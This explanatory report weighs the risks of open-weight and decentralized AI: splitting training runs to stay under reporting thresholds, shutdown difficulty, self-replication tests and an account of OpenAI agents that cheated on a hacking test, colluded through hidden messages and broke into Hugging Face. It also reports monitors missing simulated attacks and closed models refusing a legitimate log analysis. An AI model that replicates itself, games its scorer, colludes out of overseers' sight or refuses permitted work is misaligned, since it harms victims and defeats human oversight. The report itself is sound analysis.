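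Low-communication training could also help a developer avoid reporting a large run. Suppose a reporting rule applied above 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could divide a run of 2 × 10²⁵ into ten parts and rent computers from ten companies. Each company would see only 2 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold, and could not tell that the full run exceeded it. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". Their main remedy is for cloud companies to verify who their customers are and share information with one another.

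Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think the danger is overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, they say that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a leading model, even across many sites. Governments could monitor those companies and their chip purchases. Building many small centres in secret would also be difficult, because connecting them would take conspicuous amounts of fibre-optic cable. This argument is strongest for the largest training runs and weaker for a model of GPT-4's size, which a network like Folding@home might just be able to train without any large sites.

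A public decentralized run is easy to detect because it has to attract strangers. Covenant-72B's participants registered on a public blockchain, and Pluralis shows its progress on a website. Someone who wanted to train a model in secret would probably do better with a few trusted sites than with hundreds of volunteers. For public projects, the difficulty would be deciding whom to give orders to, especially if participants could restart the work after a company withdrew. (Whether anyone could stop a finished model that runs this way is a further problem.)

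Reinforcement learning may be harder to monitor than training from scratch, since it needs less communication and can start from a published model. A group that began with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would benefit from the computing Moonshot had already paid for. Its own run could stay far below any compute threshold and still produce a more capable model than Covenant-72B. Ordinary home computers are too small to run K3.1 Pro, so they would be little use unless the group split the model between machines.

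## Could anyone shut down an open or decentralized system?

Switching off one copy of a model is much easier than getting rid of every copy. If a company finds an AI agent deleting its files, it can unplug the server. But if the agent used an open-weight model, anyone else with the weights can start another one. This matters for the risk of losing control of AI, which can arise even if nobody intends harm. For instance, a model might pick up an unintended goal in training and resist shutdown because it couldn't pursue that goal once it was off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which nobody controls the AI any longer and regaining control would take enormous resources or be impossible.

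### No single switch

A developer can't correct or withdraw a copy that someone has downloaded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the new holder can also build that copy into an agent with access to other software. The developer may never find out. A peer-to-peer network, where computers coordinate directly, would have no central server to switch off. Kryś and colleagues explain that if one machine drops out, the others can reorganize and carry on.

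Closed systems have no simple off-switch either, because they run on many machines at once, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But a closed developer at least knows which machines to switch off. OpenAI tightened its procedures after its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An automated monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. But when Anthropic tried a monitor of its own ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, it missed half of them every time and caught only eight every time.

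### Does releasing a model make loss of control worse?

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for lack of evidence that releasing model weights makes it worse, but say they will add it if such evidence appears. They have a point, because a model gets its goals and abilities from training, and publishing the weights changes neither. The most capable models are also closed, so a dangerous new ability will probably appear in one of them first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a closed developer.

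There is little good evidence about any kind of loss of control over AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. The review rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. It called the evidence on autonomous replication (an AI system's ability to copy itself to new machines) "speculative" because the only two studies had opposite results.

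These labels grade the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use, and the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier. Three of the six authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk, so they had no obvious motive to play down the evidence. Researchers can't yet establish how readily models in general would escape control, so it is unsurprising that nobody has shown a difference between open and closed ones.

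The omission also fits badly with the rest of the framework. Tse and colleagues count faults in the model itself among the sources of danger, and say that release widens every kind of source, partly because fine-tuning by many people makes behaviour less predictable. If losing control means being unable to regain it easily, it must matter that nobody can withdraw an open model. Tse and colleagues may be right that release doesn't make a model more likely to misbehave, but it is much harder to argue that release doesn't affect what anyone can do if it does misbehave.

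### The hardware for one copy

Kryś and colleagues give a better reason for calm. They argue that publishing a model doesn't immediately spread its abilities everywhere, because running a large model at scale takes specialized computers. Most people can't afford these computers, which are usually in data centres where someone can switch them off.

A rough estimate for Kimi K3 shows how much hardware one copy needs:

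- Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion weights, mostly stored in 4 bits each. At 4 bits throughout, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. Some parts use more, and AMD (2026) puts the total at 1.56 terabytes.
- The model uses only about 104 billion weights for each token. But different tokens need different weights, so all of them must stay in fast memory.
- AMD's MI355X chip has about 309 gigabytes of memory. Six chips could hold the weights, and AMD ran the model on a standard server of eight, which left room for working memory.
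- Nvidia's older H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 20 chips. Allowing for working memory, one copy would need about three servers of eight.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) gives a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s. At that price, the 24 needed to run one copy would cost roughly $1,400 to $2,300 a day, which a small company or a criminal group could afford. One copy can serve many agents (AMD's set-up allowed 64 requests at once). But 10,000 copies would need about 240,000 H100s, which would be very hard to rent or buy without anyone noticing.

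Smaller models are another matter. The table assumes about 4 bits per weight.

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Hardware for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 terabytes | One server of eight new chips, or three of older ones |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | About 160 gigabytes | Three or four H100s |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | About 14 gigabytes | One good gaming graphics card |

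The hardware argument therefore works well for Kimi K3 and hardly at all for Qwen3.6-27B, one of Alibaba's small open models. Even for large models, authorities need to know where the AI chips are before they can shut them down, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stresses in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Cloud companies' billing records already show who uses which chips, but Ansari notes that they don't cover privately owned machines.

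Another proposal is to build chips that stop working without a valid licence, though this would not affect chips people already own. Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### Can a model copy itself?

If an agent could spread to new machines by itself, unplugging one server would no longer stop it. AISI's RepliBench tests measure the skills this would take, including getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

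The models tested in RepliBench were better at getting money and computing power than at installing a copy of themselves and keeping it running. RepliBench simplifies the tasks and scores them separately, whereas a real agent would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing.

In a 2026 test, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade told each AI agent to break into a weakly protected server, copy a model's weights and software onto it, and start the copy. The open models copied themselves, while the closed models, which had no access to their own weights, copied an open Qwen model.

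| Model doing the copying | Released | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | – | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | – | 33% |

In another run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, after a single instruction. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a similar experiment on an isolated network, with a model that runs on one chip. Individual attacks often failed, but the copies kept trying, and stopping one copy did not stop the others.

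All these results come from artificial conditions. In the Palisade tests, each server had one easy flaw, no defences and suitable chips, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with enough graphics memory would probably be the main obstacle in the real world.

The tests also don't show whether a model would try to spread without instructions. Some models have tried to copy their weights when experiments gave them a specific reason, such as the news that developers would replace them. But Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

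Such an agent would keep spreading if each copy made more than one new copy on average before someone removed it, and would die out if each made fewer than one. If a copy makes *n* attempts before it is removed and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average is *n* × *p*.

Air and colleagues found that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for organizations to detect an intruder. An agent making one attempt an hour could make 240 in that time, so it would spread if more than about 0.4% of them succeeded. In the tests, the success rate of Qwen3.5-122B fell to 6% by the third machine in a chain. At that rate, each copy would still make about 14 more before being detected, but only if the internet were full of equally easy targets. Nobody has measured the success rate under real conditions, and an owner might notice a hijacked AI server in much less than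 ten days.

These experiments supply some of the evidence that Tse and colleagues found missing. A closed model would have to steal its own weights before it could copy itself, but an open model's weights are already public. In some runs, the agents downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the machine they were on. Releasing a model's weights therefore removes an obstacle to escape, though the experiments don't show that any model is about to escape.

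### Running models on pooled computers

Running a finished model on volunteers' computers is easier than training one there, because the weights don't change. As in training, the machines can divide the model's layers among themselves. An early system called Petals ran BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, but slow participants often delayed it. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) assigned layers according to the speed of each machine and its connections. On real volunteer machines, with models of up to tens of billions of weights, it processed 1.58 times as much text on average as earlier decentralized systems.

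A model the size of Kimi K3 would be much slower. It would fill about 50 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. If passing results from one machine to the next took 50 milliseconds, each token would take 2.5 seconds, and a 500-token answer would take more than 20 minutes. Developers can shorten the wait by having a small model predict several tokens, which the large model then checks at once. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) uses this method. The remaining delay might be acceptable for an agent with no deadline.

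Commercial decentralized networks exist but seem tiny. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that a network called Gonka was handling nearly 100 million tokens a day three months after its launch. ABI Research reports that Fireworks AI, an ordinary hosting company, handles 15 trillion a day, about 150,000 times as many. Gonka's participants have voting power in proportion to the computing they contribute, though part of that power depends on a deposit, so a few large contributors could probably act together to halt or change the network.

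Some people want agents that nobody can stop. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, describes "sovereign" agents that buy their own computing power through a blockchain and keep their passwords in a sealed part of a chip, where even the person who launched the agent can't reach them. People would build these agents mainly to make money. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) claims such agents already exist and cites an experiment called Spore.fun.

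The owner of the machine running the model can switch it off, so "unstoppable" is an exaggeration. However, the owner may not be able to see what the agent is doing, and the agent could move to another machine if it had the money. The people running a blockchain can also act together to reverse what happened on it. In 2016 a hacker stole money from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. About a month later, most of the network adopted a disputed change that undid the theft.

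### Who could stop what, and how fast

The times below are rough judgements that assume someone has already noticed the problem. Only the half hour for closed models comes from a company's stated procedure.

| System | Who could stop it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's machines | The developer | About half an hour |
| Large open model at a host or cloud company | The host or cloud company | Hours to days, but the user could restart it elsewhere |
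| Large open model on private servers | The owner, or authorities who know the location | Days to weeks |
| Small open model on home computers | Each owner separately | No reliable limit |
| Pooled network | Its largest contributors, or enough of the others | Days to weeks |
| Agent that copies itself | Owners of the affected machines, with help from network operators | Only if they remove copies faster than it makes them |

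For the worst cases, Gruetzemacher proposes targeting the infrastructure an AI system needs to run, including data centres, networks and power. Responders would first increase monitoring and isolate particular machines. If that failed, they would shut down parts of the internet and deny the system computing power, and as a last resort they would cut electricity. Gruetzemacher warns that losing electricity could directly affect life support for billions of people, so governments might hesitate until it was too late.

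Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. Gruetzemacher writes that responders must remove the threat before restoring services, because dormant copies could otherwise start up again. They could in principle find and delete every copy of a closed model, but with a popular open model they would also have to delete the weights from the computers of thousands of people who had downloaded them for ordinary reasons.

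## Could openness make a catastrophe less likely?

Nobody can withdraw an open model, so no company or government can cut off everyone else's access to it. Supporters of openness think this could prevent some catastrophes. On July 24, 2026, more than 200 companies and other organizations made the case for openness in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Much of the letter is about economics, but it also argues that outsiders can find faults in open models, that defenders need models as good as the attackers' own, and that it is dangerous for a few providers to hold all the advanced AI.

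### Outsiders can study the model

Researchers can usually study only the text a closed model produces. If they have a model's weights, they can also see how likely it was to give any other answer, and record the internal calculations behind the answer it gave. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) identifies no current closed model that gives researchers full access to either the probabilities or the internal calculations.

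A deceptive model could give reassuring answers in every test. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, and they often need the weights to do so. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Gemma Scope is a free set of tools that splits the internal activity of Google's open Gemma 2 models into simpler parts, many of which people can interpret. In representation engineering, researchers look for the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken it. This improved one model's results by 18% on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

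Researchers can also use the weights to find out what an attacker could do. Dombrowski and colleagues needed them to show how much dangerous knowledge people can get from a large model once its refusals are removed. That danger is greatest when the weights are public, so the finding is only partly a benefit of publishing them. Developers of closed models also benefit, because they often adopt safety techniques that others first developed on open models, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

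However, safety researchers don't need every model to be open. Gemma 2 was never among the most capable models, and researchers still learned from it. A developer could publish its weaker models and let selected researchers examine the stronger ones privately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. But some faults may appear only in the strongest models, and the developer would decide who could look for them.

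Researchers also can't answer many questions with the weights alone. To trace a behaviour to its cause in training, they often need the training data or copies of the model saved along the way, which most developers of open models don't publish. O'Brien and colleagues had to train their own models from scratch to learn what data filtering does.

Attackers can study the weights too. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that attacks developed with the weights can be stronger than the best ones developed without them. Some of these attacks also work on closed models, so transparency could make those models less safe too. Scrutiny is a good reason to publish some fairly capable models, but a much weaker reason to publish each new model that is better than the last at something dangerous.

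### Defenders can use the model too

The best evidence for the second argument comes from the hosting site Hugging Face. In July 2026 it discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems, and it tried to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial closed models blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

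Hugging Face then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Closed developers could fix part of this problem by checking defenders' identities in advance and relaxing the filters for them. But a company under attack has no time to apply for access, and may not want to send its secrets to another firm. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, but it advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

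Defenders may not move faster than attackers, and at Hugging Face they didn't, at least at first. The agents spent a weekend moving from one machine into several internal clusters, and GLM-5.2 helped staff understand the attack afterwards. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

Finding a flaw quickly also helps only if people install the fix. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a program that 1,000 organizations use, and the developer publishes a fix the next day. If half of the organizations still exposed install it each week, 125 will remain vulnerable after three weeks. A better model might bring the fix forward by a few hours, but it would do little to get those 125 to install it sooner. Meanwhile, an attacker can study the fix to work out what the flaw was.

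Nobody seems to have measured whether defenders or attackers gain more overall. François and colleagues quote officials at the US government's cybersecurity agency as saying that security specialists generally think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 fits this view, since it was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. But that balance may not have lasted, because the company's next model was much better at writing attacks.

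The comparison with security tools is weakest for biological weapons. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured before anyone can receive it. An open model might speed up some of the research, but an attacker could still release a pathogen before the vaccine is ready.

### No one group would hold all the power

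The third argument is about a different kind of catastrophe, in which a few people use AI to seize or keep absolute power. Rulers who wanted such power have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse. If one company or government had the only AI that could do those people's jobs, it would need far fewer of them. It could also use the AI to spy on opponents or break into rivals' computers. A few humans would still be firmly in control of the AI, but the result could be as hard to reverse as a loss of human control.

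Some argue that if many people have strong models, no single group can get far ahead, and others can defend their own computers, check what they are told, and carry on if a supplier cuts them off. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper says that open models "diffuse power and influence" and that this may be necessary for any good future with AI, though he spends most of the talk on how poorly their safeguards hold up. Microsoft's letter adds that each closed model is a single point of failure, which someone could break into or misuse without outsiders noticing.

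The strongest reply is that weights are of little use without computers to run them on. With the same weights, a small firm with two dozen older Nvidia chips could run one copy of Kimi K3, while a company with 240,000 could run 10,000 copies and do 10,000 times as much work. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. The letter's signatories seem to recognize the problem, because they also ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing.

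Open models also lag months behind closed ones, so someone could use an unreleased closed model to seize power before an equally good open one appears.

But people don't need to match a powerful rival to benefit from having their own model. Hugging Face needed only enough computing power to read one log, and a court or a newspaper might need no more than that to check a government's claims. Most organizations could not come close to affording the cost of training a model, but with open weights they don't have to, and many could afford to rent the chips to run a single copy. So open weights protect people fairly well against being cut off by a supplier, but poorly against an opponent with a better model and thousands of times as many chips.

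Openness also depends on a few companies' willingness to keep publishing. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, and their developers, or the Chinese government, could stop publishing them. People would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind newer ones. Hedlin wants American developers to publish more, partly so that the rest of the world doesn't have to rely on Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

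Giving more people powerful AI also lets more people misuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a joint statement by Bengio and colleagues, says that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if they stayed closed. Nobody has a reliable way to compare these two risks. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much open models add even to the risk of misuse.

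### Who makes these arguments, and what they gain

Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* that the letter appeared amid speculation that the Trump administration might restrict open models. Many of the companies that signed it would benefit if more people used such models.

| Signatories | What they do | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
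| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Sell chips | Customers who run models themselves |
| CoreWeave, Together AI, Fireworks AI | Rent out computers or host models | Customers who have no suitable machines |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Invest in start-ups | Cheaper AI for the start-ups |
| Meta, Mistral | Publish open models | Freedom to go on publishing them |

OpenAI and Google also signed. They mainly sell closed models, but both publish some open ones that restrictions might have affected. Anthropic did not sign. The letter's most persuasive safety claim is that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, a claim that doesn't help its signatories.

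François and colleagues wrote up the Columbia Convening, a November 2024 meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University paid for and hosted. Mozilla had already taken a side by helping to organize a 2023 public letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison". The co-authors include staff of Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Google DeepMind, as well as academics and people from non-profits. They do admit to large gaps, such as poor defences for AI agents against hidden malicious instructions.

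Brookings claims in a commentary that open models are easier to evaluate and can be a basis for more secure systems, but it gives no measurements to support this. Brookings has no model to sell, though its commentary is mainly about keeping the United States ahead in AI.

The companies on the other side have at least as much at stake. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed models at the frontier. Both sell access to their models, and free rivals put pressure on their prices. If their warnings led to a ban on open weights, it would remove some of their strongest competitors. Brookings worries about this kind of regulatory capture, in which powerful companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

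This doesn't make either side wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to results that outsiders have reproduced, such as the finding that a model's refusals can be removed cheaply. Admissions that go against the speaker's own interests also deserve more weight, such as Z.AI's agreement that open models need a stricter safety threshold.

### The attack came from a closed system

The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI had started testing tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Each agent was supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*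 (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that only OpenAI's staff could use. The model was therefore almost fully closed, and its sole owner had strong reasons to avoid a scandal. Keeping weights private protects against misuse by strangers but does not prevent a developer's own mistakes.

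Openness wouldn't have prevented the attack either. The model was still inside the company, so outsiders couldn't have examined it even if OpenAI had planned to publish the weights later. Outside scrutiny does little to prevent accidents that happen before release.

Having one owner made the most difference after the break-in. Hugging Face still didn't know which model was responsible when it disclosed the break-in on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the model was its own. OpenAI had records of what the agents had done, and it could deactivate the main model and restrict access to it. If a stranger had been running an open model on their own computers, the records might never have been found, and other copies of the model would have remained in use.

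OpenAI also let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, work at its offices for six days and gave them more than a thousand transcripts. But OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigators also couldn't run the main model. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one critic argues that a review on these terms can't be called independent. Publishing the weights would have let anyone test the model, but the transcripts would still have belonged to OpenAI.

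On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state claims that the company broke California's law against unfair competition and is a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the public. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and money returned to those who lost it (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta also wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices in question (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

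No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details when investigators demanded them. If that is true, an owner that can be sued can still withhold evidence. Even so, California knew which company to question. If the same agents had run on an open model that one group trained, another modified and an anonymous user deployed, the state would first have had to find these people and work out what each had done.

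## Who is to blame when many people each did a small part?

Suppose a laboratory finds in its own tests that a model can break into weakly defended networks, then publishes the model's weights. About 20 volunteers, who know one another only by screen names, remove the model's refusals and upload the result to a hosting site. Somebody reports the upload, but nobody at the site acts on it. A week later a criminal downloads the file, uses it to disable the computers of several hospitals, and demands a ransom. Surgeons cancel operations, and some patients die.

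The criminal is plainly to blame. It is harder to say what the others are responsible for, partly because the word has at least four senses:

- Someone caused the harm if it would not have happened without something they did or failed to do.
- Someone had a duty to prevent the harm if they ought to have acted against it beforehand.
- Someone deserves blame if they did wrong, could have done otherwise, and knew or should have known what they were doing.
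- Someone owes repair if they ought to pay, fix things or help afterwards.

A person can be responsible in one sense and not in another. If a small child breaks a neighbour's window, the child caused the damage and the parents owe the repair, but perhaps nobody deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) says that most philosophers have blame in mind when they discuss a group's responsibility, though more of them now also ask who should remedy the harm. (Whether a court would make anyone pay is a separate question.)

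### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the results. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to judge each person by what they caused and what they chose.

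In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson explains why two common excuses fail, the first of which is ignorance. Executives are responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By this standard, the laboratory can't excuse itself by saying it had never heard of the criminal. Thousands of stripped models were already online, so it should have expected someone to strip this one too.

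The other excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Suppose a second group of volunteers was ready to strip the model's safeguards if the first did not. The attack would have happened without the first group, so by the simple test of causation that group did not cause it. But if this excuse works for one group, it works for every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore amends the test. An act counts as a cause if the result would not have happened without that act, supposing nobody else had done enough to bring about the same result.

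Developers make a similar argument when they appeal to marginal risk. The argument matters a great deal to a regulator deciding which releases to block, but it is a weaker defence against blame, because two developers with equally useful models could each point to the other's.

Even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the harm can seem far larger than the faults. One volunteer, for example, may have spent an afternoon compressing the file. Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that often go by the same name. In a "responsibility void", no one involved is responsible for the outcome, whereas in "fragmented" responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for the hospital attack is fragmented, because the volunteers are responsible for the missing refusals and the criminal is responsible for the attack.

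Thompson's remedy is to appoint particular people to look for flaws in an organization and get them fixed. If they neglect this job and a disaster follows, it is clear whom to blame. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organization best often depend on it. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes something similar for safety-critical AI, with responsibilities assigned to each role during development.

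Oversight is easier inside one company than along a value chain. Nobody has authority over a laboratory, volunteers and a hosting site together, so a government or an industry body would have to create that oversight. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another and few keep records good enough to trace a failure.

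In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three are treating software faults as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without answering for the damage it does. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits all four for machine learning.

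Each barrier to accountability needs its own remedy. Better records would show who removed the model's refusals, but deciding whether the laboratory should have made them harder to remove requires an agreed standard of care. When someone blames the AI, it is useful to ask who gave it its task and access. Lawmakers would have to address ownership without liability.

### What developers say about their own part

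For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed the developers of an open-source deepfake project about the ethics of their work. The project lets anyone make videos that put one person's face on another's body. Widder writes in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil?* (2022) that most deepfakes online are pornography of women who did not consent to it.

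According to a summary by the software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke, the developers gave four main reasons for denying responsibility. They said that users should be free to run software for any purpose (a principle known as "Freedom Zero"), that the project was open, that technology is just a tool, like a hammer, and that deepfakes were inevitable.

The inevitability argument is the excuse that Thompson rejects. The hammer argument is better, because developers don't control what users do, but it leaves out what developers can foresee. If most people used hammers to hurt others, a hammer maker would owe an explanation. Unlike these two arguments, Freedom Zero is a justification rather than an excuse, because someone who appeals to it can admit that the software causes harm and still think the freedom is worth it. The victims might reasonably ask why they should be harmed for the sake of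 that freedom.

These interviews covered one controversial project. Developers who found the tool indefensible had probably left or never joined, so the study shows how people defend such work but not how common these views are.

Widder and Nafus (2022) found a less defiant attitude in a broader study, *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, for which they interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, academia and open-source projects. Many did not think the questions in responsible AI guidelines were theirs to answer. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this is partly because of modularity, the practice of building software from standard parts so that nobody needs to understand all of it. An engineer who adds one part may not know what data went into the others or who will use the finished product.

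Some of the ignorance is genuine. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why users may not learn of a risk: suppliers may keep it confidential, suppliers may not know they created it, or it may arise only when someone combines several suppliers' technologies. In the hospital case, the laboratory knew what its model could do and the hosting site knew someone had uploaded a stripped version, but perhaps nobody at either put the two facts together.

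Developers sometimes warn about misuse. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) counted 82 discussions of malicious use in the documentation it examined. About 63% concerned harmful or offensive content, and they were typically brief, often just bullet points. A warning shows that the developer foresaw a danger, but it does little to stop someone who intends harm.

Other open-source developers accept more responsibility. In the 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal, software for building websites, argues that the project is responsible for the decisions it controls, such as keeping a reported security flaw private until a fix is ready, but not for a fraudulent site merely because the site uses its code.

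### When nobody could have predicted the harm

In the hospital attack, somebody intended the harm. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) is about harm that nobody intended or could have predicted. Matthias starts from the ordinary rule for machines. A manufacturer describes in a manual what the machine will do, which lets the operator control it. The operator is responsible if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

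A machine that keeps learning after its sale doesn't fit this rule. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and they miss an important meeting. No operator told the lift to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, and calls such cases the responsibility gap.

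Many current models don't learn from use in this way, since their weights stay fixed after training. But Matthias thinks the makers of any neural network lose some control, because they can only find out what it does by testing it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though OpenAI never asked them to.

That incident and the hospital attack illustrate different problems. A single company was in charge at OpenAI but the agents acted in a way nobody intended, whereas many strangers contributed to the hospital attack and the model did what the criminal wanted. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the conditions that prevent accountability for AI into nine categories, and it also separates responsibility spread across organizations from technical obstacles such as opacity.

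The remedies differ too. A complete record of everyone's actions would help a great deal with the hospital attack, but for the lift it might show only that everyone had acted reasonably. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of some blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Society could also forbid unpredictable machines where a mistake would be dangerous, or require whoever uses one to pay for any harm it causes.

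Matthias's responsibility gap is probably narrower than he suggests. The lift's manufacturer couldn't predict this mistake, but it knew that a system which learns by trial and error would make some. A company that put such a system in charge of a hospital's power supply could be blamed for that choice. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn customers, but adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. That is a good defence of a cancer-detection program in a region without specialists, another of his examples, but a poor one of someone who releases an agent onto the internet for fun.

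He also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the argument, which makes the gap look wider. Even if nobody deserves blame for the lift, it can be fair to ask the manufacturer to compensate the executive.

### Can a loose group be responsible?

The volunteers who stripped the model have no leader, no legal existence and no public list of members. Many philosophers accept that an organized group such as a company can be responsible for what it does, because it has a procedure for making decisions. They disagree about whether a group without such a procedure can be responsible.

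Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even strangers can be responsible as a group. Her example, now the standard one, is a subway car in which a bully beats up a victim while the passengers watch. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, adds that no passenger could safely intervene alone, but any two could stop the beating together. If nobody acts, no single passenger can be blamed for not fighting the bully, and there was no organized group that could have decided to. Held answers that the passengers could have organized themselves, so they are to blame as a group for failing to do so, and each shares in the blame, perhaps unequally.

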